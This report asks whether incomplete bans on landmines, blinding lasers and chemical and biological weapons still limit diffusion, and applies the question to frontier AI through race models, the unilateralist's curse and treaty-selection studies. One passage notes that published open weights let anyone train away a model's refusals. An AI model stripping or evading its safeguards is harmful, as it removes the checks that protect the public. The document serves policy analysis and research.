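# Whether norms that some states and companies ignore still limit dangerous weapons and AI capabilities

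## What incomplete bans are, and the four weapons bans examined here

Treaties forbid anti-personnel landmines, blinding laser weapons, chemical weapons and biological weapons. None of these bans is complete. Some states that could make the weapons never joined, some members have broken the rules, and a few members of the landmine ban have left it. Sceptics argue that a ban binds only those who accept it, and that the governments most likely to use a terrible weapon are also the most likely to refuse. Defenders reply that a ban can make a weapon rarer and more embarrassing to own, even where a government rejects it. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, since any shared limit on the most capable AI systems would probably begin without some of the governments and companies able to build them.

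### Norms, holdouts, stigma and diffusion

A norm is a standard of conduct that actors expect one another to follow, whether or not it is written into law. A treaty is one way of writing a norm down. A partial-compliance norm is one that some capable actors reject, break in secret or abandon.

A member is a state or company that has formally accepted the prohibition. A holdout is an actor that has not accepted it and is able to build or use the prohibited thing. Non-members usually outnumber holdouts because some non-members lack that ability. Israel and Chad are both outside the ban on biological weapons, for example, but few people worry that Chad will develop them. For landmines, the two groups are nearly the same. The simplest mines can cost as little as three US dollars, according to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Anti-personnel landmines*, a teaching text on arms control, so almost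 any army and a great many rebel groups could be holdouts.

Stigma is the social and political damage an actor suffers for being seen to have or use something widely condemned. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations founded in 1992, set out to stigmatise landmines. Mines were cheap and plentiful and clearing them was slow, so the campaigners wanted soldiers to be reluctant to lay mines even when they had them. The campaign also shifted the burden of proof, so that governments that wanted to keep mines had to show that the weapon was indispensable rather than just call it useful. Stigma matters so much to the case for incomplete bans because it can affect a government that has signed nothing, though it may not affect one that does not care what others think.

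Diffusion is the spread of a weapon or capability to more actors. It can be measured by who develops, makes, trades, holds or uses the thing, and these measures may not change together. More than 50 states once produced anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's yearly survey, lists 12, of which four (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appear to be actively producing or developing mines. The other eight are listed because they have never committed not to produce them. A count of state producers also leaves out non-state armed groups, which used mines in 13 countries during the period the survey covers and build their own in several countries.

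### Never joining, cheating and leaving

A state that never joins a treaty breaks no promise, and its position is public. Its reasons may be military or may concern its neighbours. The United States stayed out of the landmine ban, arguing that it still needed the weapon on the Korean peninsula (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Armenia declared in 1997 that it supported the ban but would accept binding obligations only if other states in its region did the same, and this is still listed as its current position (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025). This is reciprocity, which means complying only if the adversary complies too. A government outside a treaty may still behave much as a member would, so membership and compliance need separate counts.

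Cheating means breaking the rule while remaining a member. Some cheating is open and undisputed. Greece and Ukraine still hold landmines that they had promised to destroy, Greece by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010. In other cases the facts are contested. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of using mines along their disputed border, and Cambodia denied it. Concealed cheating does a kind of damage that an open holdout does not, because the other members keep restraining themselves in the false belief that the cheater is complying, and may dismantle defences that they would have kept against a declared non-member.

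A member of the landmine ban may legally withdraw six months after giving formal notice, provided that it is not in an armed conflict at that point. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) recorded filings by five European states, all of which have since withdrawn. Ukraine, which is at war, has declared its obligations suspended, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. A withdrawal shows other members that a government which once accepted the norm has changed its mind about the burden of following it, which they could not learn from a state that never joined.

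### The four bans

**Landmines.** The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, forbids members to use, produce, store or transfer anti-personnel mines and requires them to destroy their stocks. It covers explosive devices set off by the victim's presence, proximity or contact, but not mines that need the weight of a vehicle. It took effect on 1 March 1999. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), a November wire story, puts membership at 162 countries. That matches Landmine Monitor's count of 166 a year earlier, minus five departures and plus Lebanon, whose accession Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times* (2026) announced in May. Non-members include China, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United States, Iran, Myanmar and both Koreas. The treaty has no permanent inspectorate.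 Article 8 allows fact-finding missions, and ZimLII's *Anti-Personnel Mines (Prohibition) Act*, the Zimbabwean law that carries out the treaty, has rules for receiving one. Otherwise, members report on themselves and campaigners do most of the monitoring.

**Blinding lasers.** The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is an annex to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The text in Legal Tools' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bars members from using laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or transferring them to anyone. It does not forbid developing or storing such weapons, and it exempts blindness that is a side effect of another legitimate military use of a laser. The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998 and has 111 parties. Unusually, the major military powers have joined. The United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux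 armes à laser aveuglantes*, the official list in French, includes the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. South Korea joined the parent convention but is not on that list, and *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), shows that Iran and North Korea are outside the parent convention. The protocol does not provide for inspections. The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* includes a statement China made on signing the parent convention, complaining that the lack of any supervision or verification weakened its binding force. The 1995 protocol added neither.

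**Chemical weapons.** Two treaties make up this ban. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which took effect on 8 February 1928 and now has 146 parties, forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It leaves states free to develop, produce and store them, as AMPEID's database entry *Geneva Protocol* notes. Many governments joined with reservations, usually to keep the right to answer a chemical attack in kind, though a good number have since dropped or modified them. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention extended the ban to development, production, stockpiling and transfer. It took effect on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. OPCW (2025) lists the same four states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical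 Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, sends inspectors to check members' declarations and oversee destruction. None of the other three bans has a permanent inspectorate.

**Biological weapons.** Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 26 March 1975, undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The test is purpose, so a laboratory may hold a dangerous bacterium for vaccine work but not for use in a weapon. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) lists 189 members. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed. (*Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives 190 members,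 but the UN toolkit names every state outside the treaty.) Israel and Egypt, and perhaps Syria, have the scientific base to count as holdouts. Cost does not explain their absence, since UNODA estimates that Israel's assessed contribution would be about $12,000. The treaty has no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). Instead, members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations on matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease.

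### What a comparable norm on AI would forbid

The four bans prohibit different acts. The blinding-laser protocol covers only use and transfer, while the landmine, chemical and biological bans extend to production and possession. Anyone drafting a norm on AI would also have to choose which acts to prohibit, and most proposals so far would stop developers from creating certain systems at all.

Two of the candidates come from a statement that Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed in Beijing in March 2024. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and that none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. A third is superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future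 of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban on its development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely.

All three concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A norm on these models is hard to draft because they have so many uses. A landmine has one use, but a model that could help design a pathogen can also help a student with chemistry. The purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention would allow nearly every such model, because nearly every one has a peaceful justification. A norm on AI would probably need to be based on what a model can do, whatever its developer intended. Another difficulty is that a capability only a few companies can produce this year may be within reach of many more in a few years. The number of potential holdouts would then grow even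 though the norm had not changed.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, or parameters, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model later. Once it publishes them, anyone with the hardware can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals, and the company cannot recall the copies. In the terms of the weapons treaties, publication is a transfer to everyone at once. A single developer who rejects the norm and publishes could therefore give the capability to actors who could never have built it, whereas a state that lays its own mines does not give that weapon to anyone else.

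### The question

Compared with no norm at all, does an incomplete norm change who acquires the capability, when they acquire it, or how they use it?

This report compares each ban with a world that has no such norm, rather than with the past or with perfect compliance, a standard none of the four bans would meet. Landmines show how easily these comparisons get confused. A critic of the mine ban can point out that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, a five-year high. A supporter can answer that in the 1990s, before the treaty, estimates ran to about 26,000 mine victims a year. Judging the ban's effect requires an estimate of how many people mines would have hurt in 2025 if governments had never agreed to it, and neither figure provides one.

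A ban can change who has a weapon, when they get it or how they use it, without changing all three. It might not reduce the number of governments that own the weapon but still keep them from using it in war. It might only delay acquisition, which could help a good deal if others use the time to prepare defences, but very little otherwise. Near-universal membership does not show that a treaty has had any of these effects, because the states that signed may be the ones that never wanted the weapon.

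## How the number of holdouts changes the result

Most of the states able to build a weapon may accept a ban on it while a few refuse. Whether those few defeat the ban's purpose depends on how each state's actions combine to produce the harm that everyone suffers.

### Additive and single-actor outcomes

Economists had usually assumed that individual contributions to a public good, such as a flood defence that protects people whether or not they helped to pay for it, add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contributor supplies, as with a dyke around an island, where the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to the original paper, writes this rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is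 the amount the community gets. Under the best-shot rule, X is the largest single contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

In theory, people shirk least under the weakest-link rule, because a shirker lowers their own protection along with everyone else's, and most under the best-shot rule, because one person's effort makes the others' unnecessary. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and their subjects behaved much as the theory predicted.

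The same rules apply to harms. An additive outcome, such as the number of mines laid, improves a little with each actor who complies. One non-complying actor is enough to cause a single-actor outcome, such as the release of a contagious pathogen. The least careful actor then sets the level of safety for everybody, so protection follows the weakest-link rule. But Hirshleifer's encouraging result about weakest links doesn't carry over, because it assumes everyone wants the protection. A government that wants the weapon contributes nothing, which reduces everyone's protection to zero however hard the others try.

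When harm is additive, a ban can do a lot of good despite many holdouts, provided that the holdouts are not the main users. If 100 armies each lay the same number of mines and 80 of them stop, harm falls by 80%, less whatever the other 20 add in response. If those 20 lay 50% more mines, harm falls by 70%. They would have to lay five times as many as before to cancel the gain. But if the 20 holdouts had been laying 80% of the mines, the total would fall by only 20% when the other 80 armies stopped, even if the holdouts added none.

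### When one actor is enough

For a single-actor outcome, suppose that each of n actors independently has a probability p of causing the disaster over some period. The chance that a given actor does not cause it is 1 − p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each actor independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster (p = 0.1), the total risk is 65% with ten actors, 27% with three and 10% with one. So if seven of the ten comply, the risk falls by more than half. People who argue that one holdout makes a ban pointless are in effect assuming that p is close to 1.

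| Chance that each actor causes the disaster | Ten actors | Three actors | One actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 27% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 99.9% | 90% |

Each actor that drops out reduces the risk by more than the one before. At p = 0.1, going from ten actors to nine cuts the risk by about four percentage points, and going from one to none cuts it by ten. At p = 0.5, the first departure cuts it by about a tenth of a point and the last by fifty. If most of the capable actors would eventually misuse something, a ban on it therefore achieves very little until it is nearly complete.

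All of this assumes independence, meaning that one actor causing the disaster doesn't change the chance that another will. Laboratories that rely on the same mistaken safety manual are not independent. In the extreme case, either all ten actors cause the disaster or none does, so the risk is 10% with ten actors or with one, and nine of them could give up the technology without reducing it. In a milder case, suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology is harmless, and that otherwise each actor has a 20% chance of causing disaster. Each actor's overall chance is still 10%, but the risk with ten actors is 45%, not 65%. Dependence can also raise the risk. If one actor's attempt would deter all the others, so that at most one ever acts, the probabilities add, and ten actors make the disaster certain.

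The formula also gives every actor the same p, which makes most bans look more effective than they are. If seven cautious governments each have a 1% chance and three reckless ones each have a 30% chance, the combined risk is 68%. If only the seven cautious governments sign, the risk falls to 66%.

### Holdouts who mean well

p can be high even without malice or ambition. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group of actors who care only about the common good can run into the same problem. In one of their examples, a team of vaccine researchers accidentally makes an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes common knowledge.

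In their model, an initiative has a true value, which may be negative. Each actor estimates that value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is just under 50% with four actors and 58% with five, even though none of them is selfish and each is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. The risk grows because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and in a larger group that actor is likely to overestimate the value by more.

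The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one actor can block something worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of treaties that take effect only once every signatory has ratified. If a good treaty needed ten governments, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, it would have a 65% chance of failing. This is a decent argument for accepting bans that some governments haven't joined.

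Their remedy, the principle of conformity, is that actors in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could pool their information, hold a vote, or demand a better estimate before going ahead. In one version of the model, four actors do best if each acts only on an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero. American microbiologists deferred to the group in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the group should let a country vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result.

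The curse depends on actors taking their own estimates at face value. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyses what happens if they don't. A researcher deciding whether to publish a risky paper can reason that the decision matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case the others have probably judged the paper harmful, which is a reason to doubt a favourable first impression. With 15 researchers whose impressions are right 75% of the time, a harmful paper has about a 99% chance of being published if they all follow their impressions. If they all reason this way instead, each one with a favourable impression should publish only about 15% of the time. The chance that a harmful paper is published then falls to about 43%, and it does not approach 100% as the group grows. However, a beneficial paper then stays unpublished about 18% of the time.

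Another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, objects that lone dissenters have done far more good than harm, citing Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman among its examples. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a hard case. On weapons technology, the post argues more narrowly that the dangers are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor. That seems right about most holdouts from weapons bans, which knowingly seek a military advantage. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ applies whatever the holdout's motive, but the remedies depend on it. Sharing information may persuade a government that has misjudged the danger, but it gives no reason to stop to one that has judged the danger correctly and accepts it.

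Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks it matters less in practice where safeguards exist. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the problem. International negotiations provide a similar check on projects that affect many countries. Armstrong expects the curse to do the most damage with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, where such safeguards are missing, and thinks future AI has all three features.

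### How much time restraint buys

Restraint can also delay the first development of a dangerous weapon or AI capability. The standard way to estimate the delay comes from the economics of patent races. It assumes that each actor's development time follows an exponential distribution, so an actor that has not yet succeeded has the same chance of success every year. Loury (1979) used this model for competing firms in *Market Structure and Innovation*. In the model, the actors' rates of success add up, and each actor's chance of being first is its share of the total.

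If each actor would need 20 years on average to succeed, its rate is 1/20 a year. Ten actors have a combined rate of 10/20, so the expected wait for the first success is 2 years. Two actors have a combined rate of 2/20 and an expected wait of 10 years. Restraint by eight of the ten delays the first success by eight years on average. As with the probabilities, most of the gain comes from the last actors to stop. The first to stop adds less than three months to the expected wait, and the ninth adds ten years.

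If one actor is far ahead, the delay depends mostly on whether that actor stops. Suppose the leader needs 2 years on average and nine laggards need 100 years each. With all ten at work, the expected wait until one succeeds is 1.7 years. If the nine laggards stop, it rises to 2 years, a delay of less than four months. If only the leader stops, it rises to about 11 years.

Even those four months depend on the exponential assumption, which gives every laggard a small chance of immediate success and implies that a project is no nearer completion after 15 years than on its first day. That might be reasonable for a search that needs one lucky idea, but it is a poor description of building a factory. If the leader will finish in three years and nobody else can finish in under ten, restraint by the laggards doesn't delay the technology at all. The laggards might also have held back without a norm.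 In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on risky technology races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms and assume that whether disaster strikes depends directly only on the more advanced firm's technology. Under that assumption, laggards can reduce the danger only by changing what the leader does.

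### Fewer rivals and a safer leader

There is a reason to think that norms can limit dangerous weapons and AI capabilities even when some states and companies ignore them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though the model is also meant to cover other technology races. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

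Suppose first that all the teams know one another's capabilities. The strongest team always wins, and its level of safety is its capability lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Take three teams with capabilities of 2.0, 1.7 and 1.2, and enmity of 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If the second team accepts a ban and drops out, the lead widens to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%, because the same team can now take more precautions and still win. If the third team drops out instead, the risk stays at 70%. The runner-up's compliance with a ban can therefore greatly reduce the risk even when the leader stays outside it.

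The number of teams has a clearer effect when nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk ε of disaster, which matters only in the 1/n of cases where the team wins. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten. Extra teams raise the risk by making each team less careful, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins. They don't add chances of an accident, as they do in 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because only the winner can cause the disaster.

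Adding rivals can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the big risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. The result depends on μ, the weight of skill relative to corner-cutting. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the model's formulas give a risk of 56% for two teams and 72% for five. With μ at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, so a ban that reduced the number of teams would slightly raise it.

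The model by Armstrong and colleagues makes the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a state slightly behind still has a chance, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is decisive. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities often makes teams more reckless, but the later paper finds that once luck plays a large enough part, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Another limitation is that the teams choose once and at the same time, so none can watch a rival slow down before deciding what to do, as a holdout can when other states sign a treaty.

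### How holdouts respond

The risk and delay calculations so far assume that the holdouts' behaviour stays the same. Holdouts may speed up because the prize for being first has grown, or slow down because members no longer supply them with ideas and parts. In the delay example, two of the ten remain as holdouts and the expected wait is 10 years. If both double their pace, the wait falls to 5 years, and if both work at half speed, it rises to 20. They would have to work five times as fast to bring the wait back to the original 2 years.

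Economic theory does not settle whether the remaining firms would invest more or less when a ban removes some of their rivals. In Loury's model, firms commit all their research money at the start, and each invests more when it has fewer rivals. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed the model so that firms also pay as they go until one of them wins. With that change, having fewer rivals led each firm to invest less. A weapons programme has both upfront and ongoing costs.

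*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any company destroys them all. If one company slows down, its rivals are more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but an extra month's lead can also become more valuable, which is a reason to speed up. For small changes in speed among N similar companies, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company would have without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. That multiple is three for three companies and eight for four, so rivals are more likely to speed up in a larger field.

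Gan also works through an example of a large change, with three companies and an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe if all of them race. If one company cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three jointly, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If the rivals didn't respond, it would fall only to about 61%. A rule binding all three would lower it to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves 27% of the possible reduction. Gan's inputs are illustrative, not forecasts, but the example shows that one company's restraint can lower the risk even if its rivals don't follow.

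Whether rivals can see each other's restraint may matter as much as the size of the prize. In *Racing to Ruin*, when the danger is high enough, each firm would rather stop if the other stops too. If both can see a stop immediately and each knows that the other is rational, they stop at a definite point. If each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race until disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady pace. Racing is the only possible outcome when the danger is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and either is possible in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

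There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in this position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played two-player races. In each round a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and unsafe moves added to the risk of a setback at the end. Players chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had chosen it, and tended to choose it when they were behind. This fits the idea that visible restraint encourages restraint. The evidence is weak, however, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after the hypotheses they had registered in advance failed, and because the setback hit only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster of the kind discussed here would hit everyone.

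The other response, slowing down for lack of ideas and parts, depends on how much the holdouts were getting from members. An army that makes its own cheap mines needs little from others, but a state that relies on foreign research or specialised equipment could lose years. That would happen only if members stopped publishing the research and selling the equipment, as well as building the technology themselves.

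In Gan's model, cutting off the supply of ideas holds back the laggards but also encourages every company to race for a lead. If they all published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technological competition named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggests a trade in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides keep the bargain out of self-interest, without anyone to enforce it. A holdout that is already in the lead has less reason to accept such an offer, since it has less to learn from the others.

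## How to tell whether a ban caused the restraint

The calculations of risk and delay above assume that the actors who comply with a ban would otherwise have gone ahead. Often they wouldn't have, because governments most readily accept bans on weapons they never wanted. This selection effect can make a ban look completely successful even if it changed nobody's behavior.

Suppose that 100 states could build a weapon and only 20 want it. If the other 80 sign a ban and the 20 build the weapon, every member complies and the ban has changed nothing. Now suppose that five of the 20 give in to pressure, sign and drop their programmes. The ban has cut the number of armed states by a quarter, but the compliance rate among members is still 100%. An observer who sees 85 compliant members and 15 armed outsiders can't tell whether five of the members gave up weapons programmes or none did.

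### Easy treaties and hard ones

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that states keep most of their treaty promises and that punishment has little to do with it. When a state did break a rule, these scholars usually blamed vague wording, a lack of means or upheavals beyond anyone's control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought it proved little. They imagined a school board member who wants to show that rehearsals waste money. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut none, and hears about as few mistakes in both. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating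 one they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. Each gains by cheating on an agreed cut, and the only penalty is that the other raises its own tariffs again. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper treaties need heavier punishment, so states that are unwilling to punish one another tend to sign shallow treaties, which they then keep.

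The American and Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s fit this account. The 1972 interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building, but let both sides add submarine-launched missiles. SALT II, the treaty that followed, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The naval limits that the main sea powers accepted after the First World War were much stricter, and members cheated. Two American aircraft carriers each displaced nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced.

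The agreements of the late 1980s and early 1990s are harder to explain in this way, because they made deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system had disappeared, so its behaviour could no longer serve as the baseline. That is reasonable for the later agreements, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, four years before the Soviet collapse. The answer also makes the theory hard to refute, since its supporters can attribute the success of almost any deep treaty to some change in the states that signed it.

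Other sceptics think arms control does harm. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, reviews a century of agreements and finds that they repeatedly left the United States worse off because it expected its partners to keep their word. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about shallow treaties. An agreement that leaves the United States worse off has presumably made it do something it would not otherwise have done, so the agreement constrains at least one member.

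### Screening and constraining

A treaty screens if it attracts states that would have complied anyway, and it constrains if it makes members behave better than they would have outside it. One long dispute over how to distinguish these effects is about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict the payments their residents make abroad for imports and other current dealings. The case comes close to isolating the effect of the promise itself, because the Fund doesn't directly reward acceptance or punish a breach, and researchers can see which governments impose restrictions each year.

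Beth Simmons, a political scientist, estimated in 2000 that signing the International Monetary Fund's Article VIII commitment not to restrict current-account payments made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict them. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that this was like testing a drug by letting people decide whether to take it. Among the states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. The Fund also tended to urge states to sign only once they had lifted most of their restrictions. An unmeasured factor, such as a government's commitment to open markets, might explain both why states signed and why they avoided restrictions.

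To allow for this, von Stein estimated three equations together: one for whether a state signs, one for how signers behave and one for how non-signers behave. This allowed for unmeasured factors that affect both the decision to sign and later conduct. With this correction, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a state's first year of liberalisation and by almost nothing after that.

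Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. A government may sign intending to comply and later be tempted to break its word, which its signature makes more embarrassing. They also argued that good behaviour before signing may be an effect of the treaty, since a government that plans to sign has a reason to start complying early. They showed that correcting for selection had lowered the estimate by only about four points. Most of the gap between the two results came from other modelling choices, mainly how each model handled the time since a state's last restrictions.

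For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins used matching. They paired each state that signed with one that didn't but that beforehand had the same record of restrictions and similar income, democracy and openness to foreign capital. Signing lowered the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24 percentage points, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 43. They found partners for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signers, so the estimate leaves out the signers least like any non-signer.

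Matching can pair states only on characteristics that somebody has measured. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, illustrate the danger with an American experiment on phone calls urging people to vote. Researchers used matching to compare two groups who had received no call, and still found a 5.6% difference in turnout, which the calls could not have caused. In simulations with a hidden common cause, matching missed the true effect by 41% to 145%.

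Braumoeller and colleagues then reanalysed the Article VIII data with a model that allows for unmeasured causes but makes weaker assumptions about them than von Stein's. They estimated that signing made signers about 6 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, and that an effect of roughly that size lasted for a decade. They also estimated that signing would have made non-signers 10.5 points less likely to do so. This fits the screening argument, which implies that non-signers would have had to change their behaviour more.

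The 2018 estimate is probably the best of these, because it allows for both screening and constraint. It suggests that a promise with no direct penalty changes behaviour a little. A weapons ban might have less effect than a currency rule, because a government that keeps the ban could lose a war as a result.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* names eight states that stayed out of the treaty at first: France and China, which already had the bomb, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. All but India, Israel and Pakistan later joined. However, Argentina and Brazil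 joined only after civilian governments had replaced military ones, and that change could explain both why they joined and why they lost interest in the bomb.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from how much countries wanted nuclear weapons in the first place. Using data for 1970 to 2000, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, and used this and other characteristics as a proxy for its interest in nuclear weapons. They then compared otherwise similar country-years inside and outside the treaty. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% a year for non-members and 1.14% for members. If those figures are the chance of starting a programme, and each year is independent, about half of the non-members would start one within ten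 years, compared with 11% of the members.

That is a very large effect. In *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, Danny Bressler calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but he doubts that statistics can settle the question. Some governments joined the treaty because they had no interest in the bomb. Others wanted it but gave in to allies, to the offer of civilian nuclear technology or to the fear of becoming outcasts, and then found inspectors in their way. In other countries, a later government regretted joining but found it too risky to leave. The data list all of these countries simply as members, and all have a motive to claim that they never wanted the weapon.

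Matching on estimated preferences helps only if the estimates are good, and governments hide the information that would improve them. Bressler notes, however, that by Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks, a hidden factor would have to be quite powerful to reverse their result. The exact dates when some secret programmes started or stopped are also unknown, and so few countries have built nuclear weapons that reclassifying a handful of cases can change a finding. Fuhrmann and Lupu tallied 13 quantitative studies, of which six associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

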